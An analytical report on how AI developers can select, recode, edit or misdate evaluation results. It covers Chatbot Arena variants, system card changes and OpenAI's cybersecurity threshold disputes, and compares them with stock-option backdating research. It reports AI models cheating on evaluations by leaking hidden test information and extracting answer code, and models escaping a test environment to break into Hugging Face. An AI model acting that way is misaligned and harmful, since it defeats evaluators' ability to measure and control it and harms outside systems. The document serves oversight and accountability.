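The best-known study of selective reporting in AI concerns Chatbot Arena, which measures how popular models are, not how dangerous. A user types a request, sees answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. A statistical method, the Bradley–Terry model, turns the votes into a score for each model. In 2025, developers could enter unreleased variants under false names, see how they scored and publish only the one they chose.

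*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined about 2 million of these contests, covering 243 models from 42 developers between January 2024 and April 2025. To find the private variants, the researchers collected another sample of contests from the site between January and March 2025. They attributed 27 variants to Meta in the run-up to its Llama 4 release and 10 to Google. Meta's total rises to 43 if a separate leaderboard for models that handle images is included.

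The researchers argued that choosing the best of several noisy scores inflates the result even when all the variants are equally good. To test this, they entered the same checkpoint twice without telling the operators. It scored 1,052 under one name and 1,069 under the other, and four other models ranked in between. Two slightly different variants of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097. The paper acknowledges that several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which makes both models and competes on the leaderboard.

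The operators, now called Arena, disputed much of this. They said that their policy on unreleased models had been public since March 2024, that any developer could enter several variants if there was capacity, and that they had helped Cohere test nine models that year. They also noted that the margins of error on the two identical entries, roughly 20 points either way, overlapped. They are right that the 17-point gap is no evidence of a difference in quality, but the researchers knew the entries were identical, and their point was that luck alone could move a model past four competitors.

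The two sides also disagreed about the size of the effect. The paper gives inconsistent figures, with a gain of about 100 points from 10 variants in one place and about 50 points from 20 variants in another. Arena's own simulation gave about 11 points after 50 variants and 3,000 votes. Its technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, says the researchers' result depends entirely on how much variation they assumed. That assumption seems to be the main reason for the gap, since Arena simulated identical variants, while the paper's argument allows for variants that differ in quality. If they do differ, picking the best one is ordinary product development, provided the company releases that one.

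Arena also said that new votes soon correct a score inflated by luck, and promised to mark some scores as provisional. In September 2025 Arena, then called LMArena, published a policy that went further than this promise by marking any score from before a model's release as preliminary until enough new votes arrive. The policy still allows private variants, and Arena still sends their results only to the developer, so the public never learns how many there were. The researchers had asked Arena to publish every score permanently.

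Even Arena's smaller estimate would matter in safety testing. A developer hoping to avoid extra safeguards would choose the lowest score, and because a capability test gets no new votes to correct a lucky result, a false "not reached" could stay in the record indefinitely.

### Changing the scoring rule after seeing the results

Even if the company had disclosed all three March runs (52%, 71% and 55%), it could have chosen how to combine them. The highest score is 71%, the average is 59.3% and the median is 55%, so only the highest exceeds the 60% threshold for a closer look. Each of these rules would be defensible if the company had chosen it before the test, but choosing afterwards would let the company pick the result it prefers.

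A developer's published figures can reveal such choices if they are detailed enough for readers to recalculate the results. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.3-Codex gives an older model, GPT-5.2-Thinking, a pass rate of 47% on the simulated break-ins. This is seven passes out of 15 scenarios, but the table has no result for that model on four of them. Counting only the 11 scenarios with a result, the rate would be 64%.

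The same table lists GPT-5.2-Codex as passing a scenario called Leaked Token and GPT-5.3-Codex as failing it. The accompanying text instead credits GPT-5.1-Codex-Max with the pass, but this is probably a slip, because OpenAI's published totals match the table. OpenAI repaired the scenario after finding an unintended flaw in it during the release of GPT-5.2-Codex. Without the run logs, readers can't tell whether GPT-5.2-Codex passed before or after the repair, so they can't compare it fairly with GPT-5.3-Codex.

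Sometimes a developer gives less weight to scores. Anthropic had set benchmark levels below which it could readily rule out a higher threshold for automated AI research, and Opus 4.6 roughly reached them. Anthropic then ruled out the threshold mainly on qualitative impressions and a staff survey. It disclosed this in the model's system card, and a benchmark that has become too easy for a model is a poor basis for any finding. But a company could do the same thing to avoid an inconvenient score.

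Changes to the software that applies the rule can also change the rule. Anthropic used Opus 4.6 extensively to debug the systems evaluating it, analyse the results and fix problems under time pressure. Anthropic judged the risk from this to be small, but warned that teams in a hurry may accept code changes they don't fully understand. A faulty fix could unintentionally alter scores.

Rule changes leave traces in old versions of the scoring code, draft reports and staff messages, which employees and investigators with access could find. Outsiders can detect a change only if the company published or registered its rule beforehand, or announces the change. ARC Prize, a foundation that sets reasoning tests for AI, announced two changes in April 2026. Its *ARC-AGI Toolkit Changelog* records that it changed the human baseline on each level from the second-best person to the median person, and raised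 the maximum score per level. Both changes make high scores easier to get. Because the entry is dated, readers can tell that a score published before 14 April used the older rule.

### Recoding unclear answers

Some attempts, such as refusals, are neither clear successes nor clear failures. On one of OpenAI's biology tests, GPT-5.2-Thinking refused or gave only a partial answer 30% of the time, so its score could change by up to 30 points depending on whether those responses count as successes or failures.

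Cheating can matter even more, as the research organisation METR's measurement of time horizons shows. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes successfully half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. In June, METR (2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had cheated more often than any other public model it had tested with the same basic tools. In one case, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests that would grade it. In another, it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer.

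| How METR scored the cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| By leaving those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest, though the model's behavior was the same in all three. None of the three treatments is clearly right. A model that cheats on a task might have been able to solve it honestly, so scoring the attempt as a failure can understate its ability. Scoring it as a success gives the model credit for work it didn't do. Excluding the attempts left METR with no data on several long tasks that strongly affect the estimate, which is why that interval is so wide.

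METR reported its results carefully, giving the estimate from its standard method alongside the others and saying that none of them was robust. It concluded that the model was below OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement, but based this on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other test scores that OpenAI had supplied. A less careful evaluator could have published any one of the three numbers alone, and readers would have had no reason to suspect that the others existed.

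Recoding changes the label attached to a transcript but not the transcript itself. Anyone who has both can check the decision, but someone who has only the final score cannot. A second reviewer who labels the transcripts without seeing the first set of labels would show roughly how much the labels depend on judgement.

### Editing a published system card

Outsiders have the best chance of catching changes made after publication, because they can keep copies. On 3 September 2026, OpenAI announced GPT-6 Astra in a blog post that included test results, which it publicised at about 3:20 pm. Fortune (2026) compared copies saved by an internet archive and found that five of the figures, including the rate at which the model made things up, had changed between 3:11 and 5:20 pm. A spokesperson said that scores vary by a few points with the checkpoint, the supporting software and the run, and that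 the company had made fixes so the post gave its best estimates. This may well be true, but a company replacing ordinary results with the ones it preferred could give the same explanation.

An honest correction and a dishonest alteration look alike from outside because both consist of an old number, a new number and a reason. Suppose a model solves 71 of the tasks in the 150-task test, or 47%. Reviewers then find that five of the solutions used a shortcut, and the company lowers the score to 44%, just under the 45% line. The reviewers may have read every transcript with equal care, or they may have read only the successes and stopped once they had found enough shortcuts to get below the line. The five transcripts would be identical either way. To tell the difference, an investigator would need to know which transcripts the reviewers read, in what order, and whether they also looked for tasks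 that a broken test had wrongly marked as failures.

A dated change log makes this easier to investigate. Anthropic's log for the Opus 4.6 card gives old and new scores for BrowseComp, a test of finding information on the web. After improving its detection of cheating, Anthropic flagged three more answers by a single copy of the model and marked them wrong without rerunning the problems, which lowered the score from 83.97% to 83.73%. For a version in which several copies worked together, it flagged 11 answers, removed the leaked information and reran the problems. Eight answers were still correct, and the score fell from 86.81% to 86.57%. Marking all 11 wrong would have lowered it to about 85.9%, which readers can calculate only because the log describes both methods. According to the log, Anthropic rechecked only the best-scoring single-copy setup, so other points on the same chart may still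 include undetected cheating.

Both corrections lowered Anthropic's scores, which is modest evidence of good faith on a test where companies want high scores. A correction that lowered the score on a dangerous-capability test would deserve more suspicion, because a lower score there would benefit the company.

Change logs also record changes in wording. In February 2026, Anthropic changed a description of its commitment to write risk reports from "all future models" more capable than Opus 4.5 to "all future frontier models". The added word narrows the commitment, but Anthropic explained that it was matching the original wording in the Opus 4.5 card, which anyone can check. A correction to the Claude Opus 4.8 card is harder to check. Anthropic changed "a 1M token limit" to "an unlimited token budget" (a token is a small chunk of text). The original author may have misdescribed the setting,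 but readers would need the configuration file to confirm this.

The company writes the change log, so it decides what to list and which date to give. Outside monitors provide a partial check. ConductAtlas' *Anthropic — Claude Sonnet 5 System Card* (2026) compares copies of that card from 8 and 14 July and publishes a hash of each, a short fingerprint that changes if the file does. It found 251 modified sentences, apparently almost all formatting, and a new change log with an entry dated 10 July. The copies are consistent with that date, but also with 9 or 13 July. More frequent copies would narrow the range of possible dates. No copy or change log can reveal choices staff made before the first version was published, which is when most selection would happen.

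### Leaving out contrary evidence

A summary can mislead by omission even if every sentence in it is true. Readers can't estimate the effect of an omission unless the company discloses it. OpenAI disclosed that GPT-5.3-Codex's 90% on CVE-Bench covered only 34 of the 40 challenges, so readers can calculate that the model would have scored about 76% on the full set if it had failed all six missing challenges, and about 92% if it had solved them all. Anthropic likewise disclosed that it had left the airline section of a customer-service test out of the Opus 4.6 card because the test's maintainers hadn't yet fixed loopholes that Anthropic had reported.

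Developers can leave out staff disagreement more easily than a test score, because the omission doesn't leave a visible gap in a table. At Anthropic, the Alignment Stress Testing team criticises the internal capability report before the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the company's safety framework, make the determination. If a public summary left out a serious objection, comparing the summary with that team's comments could reveal it. Only the staff involved, outside reviewers with access to both documents, and officials who obtain them by subpoena could make that comparison.

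Outside evaluators may also be unable to publish what they find. OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve METR's post on GPT-5.6 Sol. METR reports that the review did not change its conclusions, but acknowledges that OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion that relied on non-public information. If an evaluator working under such terms publishes no objections, readers can't tell whether it had none or was barred from publishing them.

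## How a determination comes to carry the wrong date

An evaluation record can include every run, correctly scored, and still mislead readers about when the developer knew what its model could do. A model usually has a capability before anyone tests for it. A single determination also involves many dates, from the saving of the checkpoint to the public announcement, and these can be days or months apart.

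### The dates for Astra

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI determined first that its Astra model's hacking ability might have reached the Critical threshold, and later that it had. On Friday 7 August, OpenAI wrote that tests run "over the past few days", together with expert assessments, had led it to conclude "last night" that it could not rule out Critical capability. Read literally, this puts the conclusion on Thursday 6 August and the tests in the days before it.

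Outsiders can confirm the date and wording of OpenAI's announcement. Nairametrics' *OpenAI flags critical cybersecurity risk in AI model* (2026) quoted both phrases the same day. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* reports that OpenAI told Axios first that Friday, and quotes a White House official saying the company had told the administration it planned to delay the release. The official didn't say when that conversation took place. If someone in the administration kept a dated note of it, the note would be independent evidence that OpenAI held its view by then.

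The announcement sets the latest possible date for the "cannot rule out" conclusion, so OpenAI can't now claim to have reached it on 20 August. It doesn't show that OpenAI hadn't reached it earlier, and readers have only the company's word for "last night". Nothing public contradicts that account. Earlier that week, OpenAI staff told the Black Hat security conference that the company was slowing its testing while it improved security, but the July break-in at Hugging Face would explain the slowdown regardless of Astra's scores. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published on 3 September, places the conclusion "soon after" the company introduced new controls in response to the break-in, which is consistent with 6 August but too vague to test that date.

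On 1 September OpenAI announced in a post that it had gathered more evidence and now believed Astra met the Critical threshold. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* describes a press briefing that day, so the date of the announcement is easy to check. OpenAI's post doesn't date the decision, which the company could have made at any point in the preceding three and a half weeks.

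During that period, on 28 August, OpenAI restarted a large training run it had paused. Readers can't tell whether the Critical decision, which triggers safeguards during development, came before or after the restart. The order may have made no practical difference. OpenAI says it put new security requirements in place before the restart, and it had already tightened its controls on Astra when it could not rule out Critical.

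| Step | What OpenAI's two posts say about the date | What an outsider can check |
|---|---|---|
| Staff save the tested checkpoint | Nothing | Outside testers' records could show that a checkpoint existed by a certain day |
| Staff run the tests | "Over the past few days" before 7 August, then more tests before 1 September | Little, except for one test built from recent security flaws |
| Someone reads the results | Nothing separate | Nothing |
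| OpenAI cannot rule out Critical | "Last night", so 6 August | That it happened by 7 August |
| OpenAI decides that Astra is Critical | Nothing | That it happened by 1 September |
| OpenAI tells the public | 7 August and 1 September | The dates and the wording |

The test built from recent flaws shows how an outsider might date a run without seeing the company's files. OpenAI worried that Astra had seen older flaws in training, so it assembled 20 serious recent ones in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, and labelled the set "June–August 2026". OpenAI could hardly have run the full set before the newest flaw became known, so if it listed the flaws, their public disclosure dates would give an earliest date for the complete test. During the test Astra also found two previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI began reporting to the software's maintainers. The day the maintainers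 received that report is the latest possible date for the run that found them.

Outside testers hold similar evidence of when checkpoints existed. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, evaluated Astra checkpoints before the release, so each of those checkpoints must have existed by the day SecureBio first used it.

Even with all these records, the question "When did OpenAI determine that Astra was Critical?" would have more than one honest answer, because the system card uses "determined" both for the August view that Astra might reach the threshold and for the later finding that it does. The two announcements are 25 days apart.

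### Backdating and late dating

Backdating means recording an event as earlier than it happened, and late dating means recording it as later. A developer gains from backdating when it did something later than it should have. If staff write a risk assessment a week after a release but date it to the week before, the assessment appears to have been done on time. Similarly, a scoring rule chosen to suit the results appears to have been chosen in advance if its date precedes the test.

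A company benefits from dating a determination later than it was made when knowing about a capability creates a duty, under the law or its own framework. Suppose staff learn on 12 May that a model already in internal use has crossed a threshold, and the required safeguards are ready on 10 June. The company went 29 days without them. If it records that staff learned on 8 June, the gap appears to be two days.

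The same company could therefore want an early date for a reassuring finding and a late date for an alarming one. Late dating is harder to rule out. If a trustworthy timestamp proves that a memo existed by 8 June, nobody can have written it in July and backdated it, but someone may still have known its contents on 12 May. To check that, an investigator has to look for an earlier trace, such as a message or a draft, and finding none proves little if the company controls the archive.

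### Moving the date without forging anything

A developer can also date a determination late when every entry in its records is true. Suppose a checkpoint saved on 1 April already has a dangerous capability. Staff postpone the test until 20 April, when a more secure environment is ready. An engineer reads the transcripts on 24 April and is alarmed. On 28 April the finding appears in a draft report, labelled preliminary, and the committee asks for an expert study. A new checkpoint arrives on 15 May, so the committee waits for the new checkpoint's results and signs a determination on 5 June. The company can truthfully give 5 June as the date of its determination, although that is 42 days after the engineer read the transcripts and 65 days after the first checkpoint was saved.

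Each delay could be sensible. Testing a model's hacking ability in an insecure environment is dangerous, as the July break-in showed, so postponing the test may be the responsible choice. But a company that would rather not know the result can always find something to improve in the test environment as a reason to wait. A long gap between the day staff saved the checkpoint and the day they tested it would be evidence of this, especially if they tested earlier models faster. Delayed sign-off leaves different evidence, such as a report finished three weeks before the meeting to approve it.

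A company can keep a finding open for as long as it likes by calling it "preliminary". OpenAI used the word for Astra on 7 August, and Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* reported that the company had not classified the model as Critical and would continue its evaluations before making a final determination. The label did not delay all the safeguards, because OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet the stricter controls. A company that took no action until its final determination would gain much more from the label. A provisional finding can also err on the side of caution. OpenAI treats Astra as High in biology as a precaution and says that further laboratory studies may change that conclusion.

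Testing a later checkpoint can also change the date of a determination. Staff ran at least one of Astra's biology tests on interim checkpoints. One version of a model can reach a worrying score in such a test weeks before the company releases another version. A developer that reported only the date for the released version would be accurate about that version but would leave out when staff first saw the capability.

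Finally, a company can reword the threshold so that a model that met the old definition doesn't meet the new one until more evidence arrives. OpenAI's posts of 7 August and 1 September define Critical cybersecurity capability in essentially the same words, so anyone can check that the company didn't delay a determination this way between the two announcements.

The test scores that a company uses as warning signs are easier to change. For the Critical threshold in biology, OpenAI set a preliminary cutoff of 0.60 on a test of predicting how well variants of a virus used in gene therapy assemble. Astra scored 0.528. OpenAI says it expects to change the methods and cutoffs for these tests as it learns more, which is reasonable for new tests. But if a later model scored 0.62 and the company then raised the cutoff to 0.65, the recorded date of crossing would move to the date when a model first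 beat 0.65.

### How researchers caught companies backdating stock options

The best-measured case of companies misdating private decisions comes from executive pay in the United States. A stock option is the right to buy a share later at a fixed price, which companies usually set at the market price on the day they grant the option. The lower the price that day, the more the option is worth. If a board grants an executive options on 100,000 shares on 21 June, when the shares cost $40, but dates the grant 3 June, when they cost $30, the executive starts with a hidden gain of $1 million.

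Like capability determinations, decisions to grant stock options took place in private, and shareholders often learned of them months later. Lie (2004), in *On the timing of CEO stock option awards*, had no access to board minutes. He used public data on 5,977 grants to chief executives between 1992 and 2002 to examine how the share price moved around each recorded grant date. For each share he calculated the abnormal return, which is the actual return minus the return a standard model predicts from the wider market's movements.

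He could classify 1,668 of the grants as unscheduled, meaning they did not fall within a week of the anniversary of a grant in the previous year. Abnormal returns averaged about −3% over the 30 trading days before these grants, +2% over the next ten days and almost +2% over the following twenty. For scheduled grants, where companies had less freedom to pick the day, the averages were roughly −1% before and +1% after.

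This was suspicious, but it had another possible explanation. Executives know about their own companies' upcoming news, so they could have arranged to receive options just before the price rose. Lie therefore looked at the part of each return that the model had predicted from the wider market. A chief executive may know that next week's earnings will be good but has little special insight into what the whole market will do in the next two days.

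Lie compared each grant date with five random dates for the same company, each one to six months away. Market-driven returns were unusually low just before the recorded grant dates and unusually high just after them. He found no statistically significant such effect for grants made within a day of the anniversary of the company's previous grant. Either executives could forecast short-term movements in the whole market, or somebody chose at least some of the dates afterwards.

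A change in the law then made a sharper test possible. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets, required executives to report option grants within two business days from 29 August 2002. Anyone who obeys that rule can backdate a grant by at most two business days, but can still time grants by forecasting the share price. Heron and Lie (2006), in *Does backdating explain the stock price pattern around executive stock option grants?*, compared unscheduled grants at large companies before and after the change. The average abnormal return fell from 1.26% to 0.27% on the day after a grant, and from 3.67% to 0.99% over the 30 days after a grant.

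Companies had also come under closer scrutiny after Enron and WorldCom collapsed, which might have made executives more careful at about the same time. To address this possibility, Heron and Lie compared 3,735 grants made under the new rule according to how quickly the executives reported them.

| Reported after the grant | Abnormal return, 30 days up to the grant | Abnormal return, 30 days after |
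|---|---|---|
| Within one trading day | −0.35% | +0.27% |
| Two trading days | −1.18% | +1.85% |
| Three trading days | −1.81% | +2.57% |
| More than three trading days | −3.14% | +7.31% |

The figures for grants reported within a day are statistically indistinguishable from zero. The price pattern is stronger when companies had more time to backdate, and greater caution after Enron doesn't explain that. Small companies filed late more often and showed stronger price patterns, so part of the difference may come from the kind of company rather than from late filing. Even so, the table is hard to explain without a good deal of backdating.

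Their next paper estimated how common the practice was. In *What fraction of stock option grants to top executives have been backdated*, Heron and Lie (2006) took 39,888 grants at 7,774 companies between 1996 and 2005. For each grant they subtracted the return over the 20 trading days before it from the return over the 20 days after it. If nobody had manipulated the dates, about half of these differences should have been negative. They took the missing negatives as a measure of manipulation:

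fraction manipulated = (P − A) / P

P is the number of negative differences they expected, and A is the number they found. About 57% of the differences were positive and 43% were negative, so the fraction is (50 − 43) / 50, or 14%. Their unrounded figure was 13.6%.

The estimate also covers other tricks, such as granting options just before good news. These seem to account for little of it, because the estimate was only 0.3% for grants reported within a day, which left almost no room for backdating. Among unscheduled grants priced at the market price, the estimate was 23.0% before the two-day rule and 10.0% after it. Under the rule, it was 7.0% for grants reported on time and 19.9% for late ones. Heron and Lie also estimated that 29.2% of the companies had manipulated at least one grant to a top executive.

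None of this showed which grants were false. Lie wrote that retroactive timing was "hard, if not impossible" to prove in individual cases. When he analysed the unscheduled grants one year at a time, his most telling result was significant at the 1% level in only one of nine years. People who could see the files identified individual cases. At the software company Mercury Interactive, an SEC inquiry led investigators to 49 instances of backdating. At another, Peregrine Systems, the SEC alleged that the administrator of the option plan had looked back over the weeks between board meetings, found the day with the lowest share price and declared it the grant date.

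### Why the same method would struggle with AI

Lie could detect backdating because the share price gave him a daily public record that the companies couldn't rewrite, and because there is no reason to expect an honest grant date to fall just before a rise in the whole market. Nobody publishes a daily measure of what an unreleased model can do, so outsiders have nothing to compare the recorded date of a capability determination with.

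Honest determinations also tend to fall on convenient dates. Two days before releasing Astra, OpenAI announced that the model was Critical. A dishonest company might choose such a date to shorten the period in which it officially knew of the capability, but an honest one would probably arrive at a similar date, because it has to finish its assessment and prepare its safeguards before a release. A cluster of determinations just before launches would therefore be poor evidence that companies had dated them late.

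A further obstacle is that there are too few cases. Suppose a researcher could classify each determination's date as convenient or inconvenient, and that honest companies would produce equal numbers of each. If developers manipulated 23% of their dates, the rate that Heron and Lie estimated for unscheduled, market-price options before the two-day rule, about 61.5% would be convenient. The researcher would need about 115 determinations to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference with a standard one-sided test at the 5% level. With ten determinations, at least nine would have to be convenient for the result to be significant. Only a few companies train frontier models, and a model rarely crosses a threshold for the first time, so 115 crossings would take a long time to accumulate. By then the companies would probably have changed their tests and thresholds several times, which would make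 the cases hard to pool.

A two-day reporting rule might still help, as it did with options, if the two days started from the right event. If they started when the company signed a determination, the rule would limit backdating but do little about late dating, because the company could sign later. If they started when a test ended, the company would have less room to delay, though it could still put off the test.

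## Disputes over what a threshold means: OpenAI's cybersecurity ratings

A correct date is of little use if people can't agree on what counts as crossing the threshold. Three times in 2026, critics accused OpenAI of ignoring its own policies when it rated, or failed to rate, its models. The two sides mostly used the same published facts but disagreed about what the policies required.

### How OpenAI defines High and Critical

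Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model can reach each cybersecurity threshold through its ability either to find and exploit software flaws or to run whole attacks. A zero-day is a flaw that the software's makers don't yet know about, and an exploit is a working attack that uses a flaw.

| | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Exploiting flaws | The model automates "the discovery and exploitation of operationally relevant vulnerabilities" | With no human intervention, the model develops "functional zero-day exploits of all severity levels" in "many hardened real-world critical systems" |
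| Running attacks | The model automates whole operations against "reasonably hardened targets" | The model devises and executes "end-to-end novel strategies" against "hardened targets", given only a high-level goal |
| What OpenAI must do | Apply strong security controls, guard against misuse before outside release, and guard against misalignment for large-scale internal use | Halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard |

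A model is misaligned if it pursues aims its developers didn't intend, for instance by deceiving them or sabotaging their work.

The framework doesn't define "hardened", "many" or "novel". A commentary on the 2025 version, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, called the High threshold "pretty vague" and the Critical one "extremely high". In a December 2025 post on cyber resilience, OpenAI said that High includes models that can develop "working zero-day remote exploits against well-defended systems". By that description, a model that finds and exploits one unknown flaw in a well-defended system may still be rated only High. To be rated Critical for such exploits, it would have to develop them across many systems and at every level of severity.

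### GPT-5.3-Codex and the safeguards against misalignment

OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High for cybersecurity purely as a precaution, though Fortune (2026) quotes Sam Altman calling it "our first model that hits 'high'" in that category. The dispute was over which safeguards that rating required.

Within days of the release, the Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies' safety promises, accused OpenAI of breaking California's SB 53 by leaving out the safeguards against misalignment. OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied and that the group had misread the framework (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*).

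The disagreement is over two neighbouring columns of a table. The column of required safeguards lists protection against misalignment "for large-scale internal deployment", with no other condition. In the risk column, OpenAI warns that models able to get past its technical controls could compromise its ability to manage every other danger. That warning begins "In conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability". Long-range autonomy is the ability to carry out, without human direction, a series of actions long enough for something like a serious cyberattack.

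In the model's system card, OpenAI wrote that it had "recently realized" its wording was ambiguous. It said it had meant to require the safeguards only for models that combine High hacking ability with long-range autonomy. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, answered that the documents didn't look ambiguous to him. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, which presents the Midas Project's side, reports that the commentators Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler agreed with Calvin.

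OpenAI's reading has some basis. Safeguards exist to reduce a risk, and the risk in the neighbouring column depends on autonomy. Elsewhere in the framework, the planned response to long-range autonomy is to require a misalignment safeguards report if the model is also High or Critical in some area, which could mean that both conditions have to hold.

An appendix to the framework, though only illustrative, makes the critics' reading more natural than OpenAI's. It lists claims that OpenAI can use to show that its protection against a misaligned model is good enough. One is "Lack of Autonomous Capability", which OpenAI could support with tests showing that the model cannot act autonomously in the way the threat model describes. Demonstrating a lack of autonomy is therefore one way to meet the requirement, whereas on OpenAI's reading the requirement does not apply to a model without long-range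 autonomy.

The difference matters because OpenAI couldn't measure long-range autonomy well. It conceded in the system card that it lacked "robust evaluations and thresholding" for this capability and relied on substitutes such as the command-line test TerminalBench. A spokesperson told Nolan that the model "did not demonstrate" long-range autonomy on these substitutes, and that internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed this. OpenAI therefore assumed that the model was High in cybersecurity because it could not rule that out, but that it lacked long-range autonomy because nobody had demonstrated it. If OpenAI had applied the first, more cautious rule to both capabilities, it would probably have needed the safeguards even on its own reading.

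The two capabilities also overlap. OpenAI said it could not rule out that GPT-5.3-Codex could automate whole cyber operations, and a model that can run a whole attack without direction comes close to meeting the definition of long-range autonomy. The evidence in the system card is mixed. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation saw the model keep making progress over tens of hours of analysis, and OpenAI wrote that the simulated break-ins suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy". But the model solved none of Irregular's multi-stage scenarios. Long-range autonomy also includes tricking people when an attack requires it, and OpenAI's hacking puzzles don't measure that.

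The protection OpenAI had in place is less disputed. For five months it had monitored its staff's use of its Codex models, but only after the fact. OpenAI acknowledged that this would not be adequate for a safeguards report on internal deployment.

OpenAI's scores on the substitute tests and the advisory group's reasoning would show how strong its case on autonomy was. To settle what the wording meant, an investigator would want drafts of the 2025 framework and any guidance staff received on applying it. OpenAI's explanation would be much more believable if it had already interpreted the requirement this way in 2025 than if it first did so when GPT-5.3-Codex was nearly ready. Even then, a court might hold the company to the ordinary meaning of the published words.

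### The models that broke into Hugging Face

In July 2026, two OpenAI models, the newly released GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased one, escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI had rated GPT-5.6 as High. On 25 July, Fortune reported that several outside experts thought the models had already met the Critical definition, which would have required OpenAI to halt their development.

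Calvin said it looked "awfully like" the unreleased model had met the definition. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, thought "a plain reading" supported that view, because the system had worked independently over a weekend and combined several zero-day exploits. But he noted that the phrase "all severity levels" might require a more serious flaw, such as one that gives an attacker control of an operating system's core. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network said that if this wasn't Critical, OpenAI needed to explain how the threshold worked.

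| Words in the definition | Reading that supports Critical | Reading that supports High |
|---|---|---|
| "all severity levels" | The exploits were serious enough for the break-in to succeed | The model must show it can produce exploits at every level, including the most severe |
| "many hardened real-world critical systems" | The break-in is a sample of what the model could do elsewhere | Two organisations' systems are not many, and a site that hosts AI models may not be critical |
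| "without human intervention" | Nobody directed the attack | Staff chose the original task and supplied the tools |
| "novel strategies" | Using unknown flaws makes an attack novel | The overall plan must be new, not only the flaws |
| "given only a high level desired goal" | The models chose to attack Hugging Face themselves | The instructions for the test may have been more specific than that |

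The public evidence doesn't establish that either model met the part of the definition about exploiting flaws, because nobody has shown that they could break into many critical systems or produce exploits at every level of severity. The break-in doesn't rule out that ability, since it is only one example of what the models did and the definition concerns what a model can do.

The critics have a better case on the part of the threshold about running attacks, which doesn't require many targets. OpenAI's description of the Critical risk gives "novel zero-days" as an example of what makes a cyber operation novel, and it includes OpenAI's own infrastructure among the systems whose compromise could lead to catastrophe. Both passages are in the risk column, which OpenAI had relied on in February to narrow its duties. If that column helps determine what the framework means, it supports the critics'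 reading here.

The remaining question is whether the targets were "hardened". Fortune describes the test environment as locked-down, but outsiders can't easily judge how well OpenAI or Hugging Face had defended its systems. OpenAI could defend a High rating by arguing that neither was a hardened target, though that would be an awkward claim to make about its own test environment.

OpenAI didn't answer Fortune's questions about whether the models were Critical, but promised a technical report after a review. On 7 August, it announced that it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra and said it had assessed "previous models, including GPT‑5.6‑Sol" as High. It also said that Astra had played no part in the break-in. OpenAI didn't give a rating in the post for the unreleased model that did take part. "Previous models" might include that model, but the statement would be accurate even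 if it didn't.

SecurityWeek's *OpenAI’s Astra Becomes First Model to Cross Critical Cybersecurity Threshold* reports that OpenAI had never before rated a model Critical. OpenAI therefore hadn't given the unreleased model that rating by September. It may have rated the model High, left an assessment unfinished, or never made a formal determination. The last is possible because the framework doesn't cover every model still in development, and the Safety Advisory Group decides unclear cases.

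OpenAI later rated Astra Critical after successful attacks on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system, which suggests a way to settle the question. If OpenAI regards success on those two kinds of software as good evidence about "many" systems, it could run the same tests on the unreleased model. It could also check its logs to see whether the unreleased model or GPT-5.6 Sol did the difficult parts of the break-in. If the unreleased model did nearly all of them, it could have been Critical while GPT-5.6 Sol was only High.

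The incident also revived the February dispute. Johnston argued that a model that had worked independently for days clearly had long-range autonomy, so OpenAI now owed the safeguards against misalignment even under its own reading of the framework. This is hard to rebut for any model that took part and that OpenAI's staff used on a large scale. OpenAI says it built a new monitoring system for long-running models and tested it on a small set of internal cases in which a model had taken misaligned actions. The system caught considerably more of these actions, and OpenAI judged the ones it missed to be low-severity. This is decent evidence that OpenAI improved its protection, but it doesn't establish that the required safeguards were in place in July.

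### The missing risk tiers

On 28 May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published its Frontier Governance Framework and said the Preparedness Framework was still the "foundation" of its approach. The newer document, which OpenAI designates as its safety framework under SB 53, covers cyberattacks, weapons (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear), harmful manipulation, and loss of control (when people can no longer reliably direct, change or shut down a model).

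*OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports the Midas Project's accusation that OpenAI has since broken the law at least three times. The group says OpenAI published no risk tiers (one to three) for the GPT-5.6 preview in June, GPT-5.6 in July or GPT-6 Astra in September. OpenAI again said it was confident in its compliance, adding that it shares its findings through system cards and safety frameworks, and that the governance document explains how its existing practices fit particular legal requirements.

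OpenAI's written commitment is narrower than the accusation suggests. OpenAI says it will estimate risks using tiers "where appropriate and practicable" and publish "details of these assessments" in system cards or other reports when it launches a model, but it never expressly promises to publish a tier number. A company could publish details of an assessment without the number, although a reader might reasonably expect those details to include the result.

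The omission matters more for some risks than for others:

| Risk | What the governance framework contains | Can readers infer a tier from OpenAI's other ratings? |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | Tiers 2 and 3 largely repeat the definitions of High and Critical | Yes: Astra would be Tier 3 |
| Biological and chemical weapons | Tiers 2 and 3 largely repeat High and Critical | Usually |
| Harmful manipulation | No table of tiers; OpenAI calls its approach exploratory | There is no defined tier to infer |
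| Loss of control | Three tiers, mostly exploratory outside AI self-improvement | No |

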